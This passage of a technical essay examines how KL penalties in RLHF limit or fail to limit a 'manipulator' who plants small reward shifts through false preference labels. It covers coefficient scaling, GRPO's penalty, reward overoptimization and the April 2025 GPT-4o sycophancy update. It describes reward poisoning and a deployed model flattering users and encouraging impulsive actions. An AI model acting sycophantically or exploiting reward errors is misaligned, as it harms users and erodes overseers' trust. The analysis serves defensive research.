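Standardizing the rewards also makes the comparison harder, because dividing the scores by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. Meta did not publish the standard deviation for Llama 2. If it was 1 in log-odds units, a shift of 0.12 in the score before standardization multiplies the favored response's odds at the optimum by about 163,000 when β = 0.01. If it was 2, the multiplier is 403, the same as for InstructGPT.

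A target divergence avoids the problem of scale. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, a controller like that of Ziegler and colleagues ends up with a β ten times larger and the same policy. But the target is an average over prompts. A divergence of 6 nats on every prompt would be enough to always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 403 attempts. If the manipulator cares about only 1% of prompts, shifting the policy by 50 nats on those prompts adds only 0.5 nats to the average, so the controller barely changes β.

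The strength of the penalty also depends on how the code combines it across tokens. Most code computes a divergence term for each token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) explains that the expected sum of these terms equals the divergence of the whole response, so summing them applies β at its stated strength. If the code averages the terms over the tokens but doesn't divide the reward by the number of tokens, a stated β of 0.05 acts like 0.00025 for a 200-token response.

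Developers may also replace the reference policy between rounds. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the second round used the first round's model as its reference, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) did the same. With this replacement, two rounds on the same rewards at β = 0.1 act like one round at β = 0.05.

### A penalty that follows a different formula

The form of the penalty also varies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compared the updates that different implementations produce. In the standard version, the pull back towards the reference policy is proportional to log(π/π_ref). GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, uses a pull of 1 − π_ref/π. For a response that has become 100 times more common, the standard term is 4.6 and the GRPO term is 0.99. The GRPO term can never exceed 1, but for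 a response that has become very rare, it can grow in size without limit and make training unstable.

With fresh samples, and with each response treated as a single choice, GRPO's version amounts to penalizing the KL divergence in the opposite order. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives the optimum for that penalty:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. The odds multiplier exp(δ/β) no longer applies. In the standard example, a response starts at 5% probability with the same reward as the others, and its reward then rises by 0.12.

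| β | Probability under the standard penalty | Probability under GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 14.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.05 | 36.7% | 61.7% |
| 0.02 | 95.5% | 84.3% |

The two penalties give similar results when β is large. At β = 0.05, GRPO's version lets the manipulator achieve far more, because its pull toward the reference model levels off as a response becomes more common. At β = 0.02, it lets the manipulator achieve less, because it heavily penalizes making the other responses very unlikely. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers, so the same β can restrain the model more on some prompts than on others.

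### Quality against distance from the starting model

The stated β is a poor guide, so the divergence a run reaches may be more informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the classic study of how true quality changes with that divergence. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

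The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Under the second, quality returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

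Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization in both.

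The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made the score level off earlier, which the researchers compared to stopping the run early. The formula for the effective β makes this plausible, because under idealized training the penalized and unpenalized runs pass through the same series of policies at different speeds. The researchers warned that the result might be sensitive to other training settings.

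This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that InstructGPT did poorly at β = 0. A run without a penalty moves further from the initial model in the same number of updates, so it can end up past the peak. A shorter run might have avoided that.

The labels in this experiment were consistent because the gold model always picked the response it scored higher, so all the decline came from the smaller models' imperfect learning. A manipulator's shift would add to these errors, and could lower quality at divergences where the learning errors alone are still harmless.

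In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a run with an adaptive controller that started at β = 0.05 began to lose reward partway through, because the growing penalty came to outweigh the reward. Early stopping would not cause this decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that true quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the scoring errors lie. Wahi argues that distance from the starting behavior can't by itself rank systems by vulnerability, because a small move can put a lot of probability on a nearby flaw and a large move can go in a direction where the scores are accurate.

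### Rewards with extreme errors

The divergence is least informative when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can then earn a very large average reward while staying close to the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues argue that a controller with a target divergence would probably not prevent this. Once the average reward is large, the policy gains more by seeking out larger scoring errors than by improving its ordinary answers, and it can do so without exceeding the target divergence.

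Two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, were tested for heavy-tailed errors. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. The larger reward model's scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. The best one scored only 2.24 and was very improbable under the chat model, with a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by only about 0.03.

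This suggests that ordinary reward models do not fail in the way the theorem describes. But nobody had planted an error in these models, and the search covered texts of at most 133 tokens. Kwa and colleagues also note that their reassuring theorem for light-tailed errors requires the errors to be independent of true quality, which is probably not the case in practice. A developer can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward, but the cap would not affect a shift of 0.12.

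### How small coefficients concentrate the output

At common KL coefficients, even small and well-behaved reward errors have large effects on the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often, the optimal policy at that setting makes the one whose reward is 0.1 higher about 10⁴³ times more likely. The optimal policy therefore has almost no diversity unless several responses have nearly identical scores. On this account, a model that always gives the same answer may simply have learned its objective well.

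Their formula also gives the β at which a higher-scoring but rarer response overtakes its rival:

β = reward lead / log(ratio of the reference probabilities)

A simulation tested the formula with two good responses, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1.0 but about 6.7 times rarer. The formula predicts that the policy's preference switches at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. For a planted response whose reward is 0.12 higher than its rival's but which is 1,000 times rarer, the switch comes at β = 0.017. The published coefficients include values above and below that.

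*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate on a few responses to the goal of maximizing average reward. A KL penalty opposes that pressure but doesn't remove it. GX-Chen and colleagues instead propose adjusting the reward of every response above a quality threshold so that all of them are equally likely at the optimum. Their method improved quality and diversity in their tests on language models and on models that design molecules.

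This would have mixed effects against manipulation. A false lead of 0.12 would no longer matter between two responses that both pass the threshold. But if false labels lifted a bad response just over the threshold, it would become as likely as each of the good ones, however rare it had been before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

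In the update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User votes sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

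OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to launch. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

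Changing the weights of several rewards can reverse a ranking even when each reward stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.7 lower on user votes. With 90% of the weight on the primary signal, the frank answer leads by 0.38. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. If both answers were equally common at the start, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would give the flattering answer 2% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither its weights nor its scores.

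The episode is good evidence that a bias in feedback can pass through a large company's training and testing and reach the public. It is weaker evidence about the role of regularization, because OpenAI did not disclose β or whether the run had a KL penalty at all. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the effect of the votes alone is unknown. Neither account suggests that anyone voted to steer the model.
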